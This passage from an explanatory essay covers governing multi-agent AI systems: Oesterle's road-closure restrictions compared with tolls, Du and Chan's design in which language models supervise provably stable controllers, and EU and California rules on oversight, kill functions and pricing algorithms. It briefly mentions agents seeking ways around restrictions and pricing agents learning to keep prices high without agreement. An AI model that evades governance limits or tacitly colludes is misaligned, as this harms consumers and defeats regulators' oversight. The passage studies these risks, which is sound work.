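*Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) develops the approach further and compares it with tolls. In a simulated network of 59 junctions, closing one road shortened the average journey by about 3%, as did tolls. Drivers who cared more about money had longer journeys under the tolls, while the closure affected rich and poor alike. Oesterle had searched for a network in which closing a road helps, so the 3% isn't evidence of how often closures would work elsewhere.

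A restriction can also lower the players' total payoff. In one of Oesterle's two-player games, forbidding an action raises the total at equilibrium from 2 to 4, but in another it lowers the total from 8 to 4. Finding the best restriction can be very hard. Oesterle cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always choose road closures that come close to the best possible result.

A rule that is the same for everyone can't make some agents do one thing and the rest another, which is also the problem with giving two identical sellers the same instruction. Oesterle suggests using chance to get around this. If a motorway entrance opens for each car with a probability of 30%, about 30% of the cars will take the motorway, and every driver has the same odds.

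Adaptation is a more serious problem. Oesterle expects agents to look for ways around any restriction that keeps them from their goals. A new rule may also cause chaotic behaviour at first, and its real effect becomes visible only after the agents have settled. Software that learns which rules work will therefore get few useful observations, and may get none if the agents never settle.

### Certifying the system around the agents

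Engineers who build power grids or teams of robots often need a proof of stability, which nobody can give for a language model by itself. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys ways to use language models in these systems anyway. Du and Chan favour a design in which the model supervises a fast conventional controller, choosing its settings every few seconds or minutes. The controller, which engineers have proved stable, runs the machine between updates.

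This lets engineers treat the model's failings as familiar problems in control theory. A slow answer is a delay, a failed call is a lost message, and a wrong answer is a disturbance of limited size. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target follows

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t)

where w is the disturbance that the model's errors cause. If w never exceeds 0.2 in either direction, the deviation cannot settle beyond 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, whatever mistakes the model makes. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state stability*: limited disturbances cause only limited deviations.

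The limit on w is hard to justify. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable. If the controller calls the model once a minute and one call in a thousand exceeds the limit, errors will exceed it more than once a day on average. Du and Chan describe their stability argument as "a design template, not a theorem", and they consider the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. They also find that guarantees weaken as a model controls the machine more directly.

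Certifying each system separately does not guarantee that they will be stable together, because one system's disturbance may depend on another's deviation. Suppose two such machines disturb each other, with each machine's w equal to 0.3 times the other's deviation. Each would be stable if the other stayed still, but together their deviations can grow by 10% a step.

A filter that cuts every disturbance to at most 0.2 would restore the guarantee, even if the models behind the disturbances kept adapting. The two machines could still drift to a deviation of 1 and stay there, so the filter is useful only if a deviation of that size is acceptable. The filter also requires a fast controller that no agent can bypass and whose behaviour engineers understand. A power grid may have such a controller, but a retail market has nothing comparable. A binding price cap serves part of the same purpose in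 a market.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, so the drafters anticipated that oversight could become a formality. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

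The Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise when they interact with other systems, and providers must, where relevant, analyse such interactions after their product is on the market. But each provider is responsible only for its own system and usually can't see the policies of other systems.

The Act also permits a form of scheduled learning. If a provider specifies in advance how a system may change and includes those changes in the first assessment, they don't require a new assessment. Ordinary retail pricing isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so none of these duties would apply to agents like the GPT-4 sellers.

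The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold applies to each model separately. Hyland and colleagues regard specialised agents as safer and think this may encourage developers to use them. A network of small models could also avoid the strictest duties, however capable it is as a whole, which is what worries Tomašev and colleagues.

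EU rules on algorithmic trading come closer to regulating a group. Trading firms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their orders, and they must test that their algorithms don't contribute to disorderly markets. Exchanges must be able to slow the flow of orders and halt trading after large price moves. A kill function protects against one firm's faulty program, but if many firms cancelled their orders at once, buyers could disappear as they did in the Flash Crash.

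Some newer rules deal with pricing software or agents directly. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others to adopt the prices they recommend. It probably doesn't cover independent agents that learn to keep prices high without agreement or coercion. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, recommends limits on what agents can access and checkpoints for human approval.

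An exchange can stop every firm's trading programs at once because all the orders pass through it. Rival shops' pricing agents don't run through a shared system like this, so a regulator that wanted to halt them would have to act on each firm separately.
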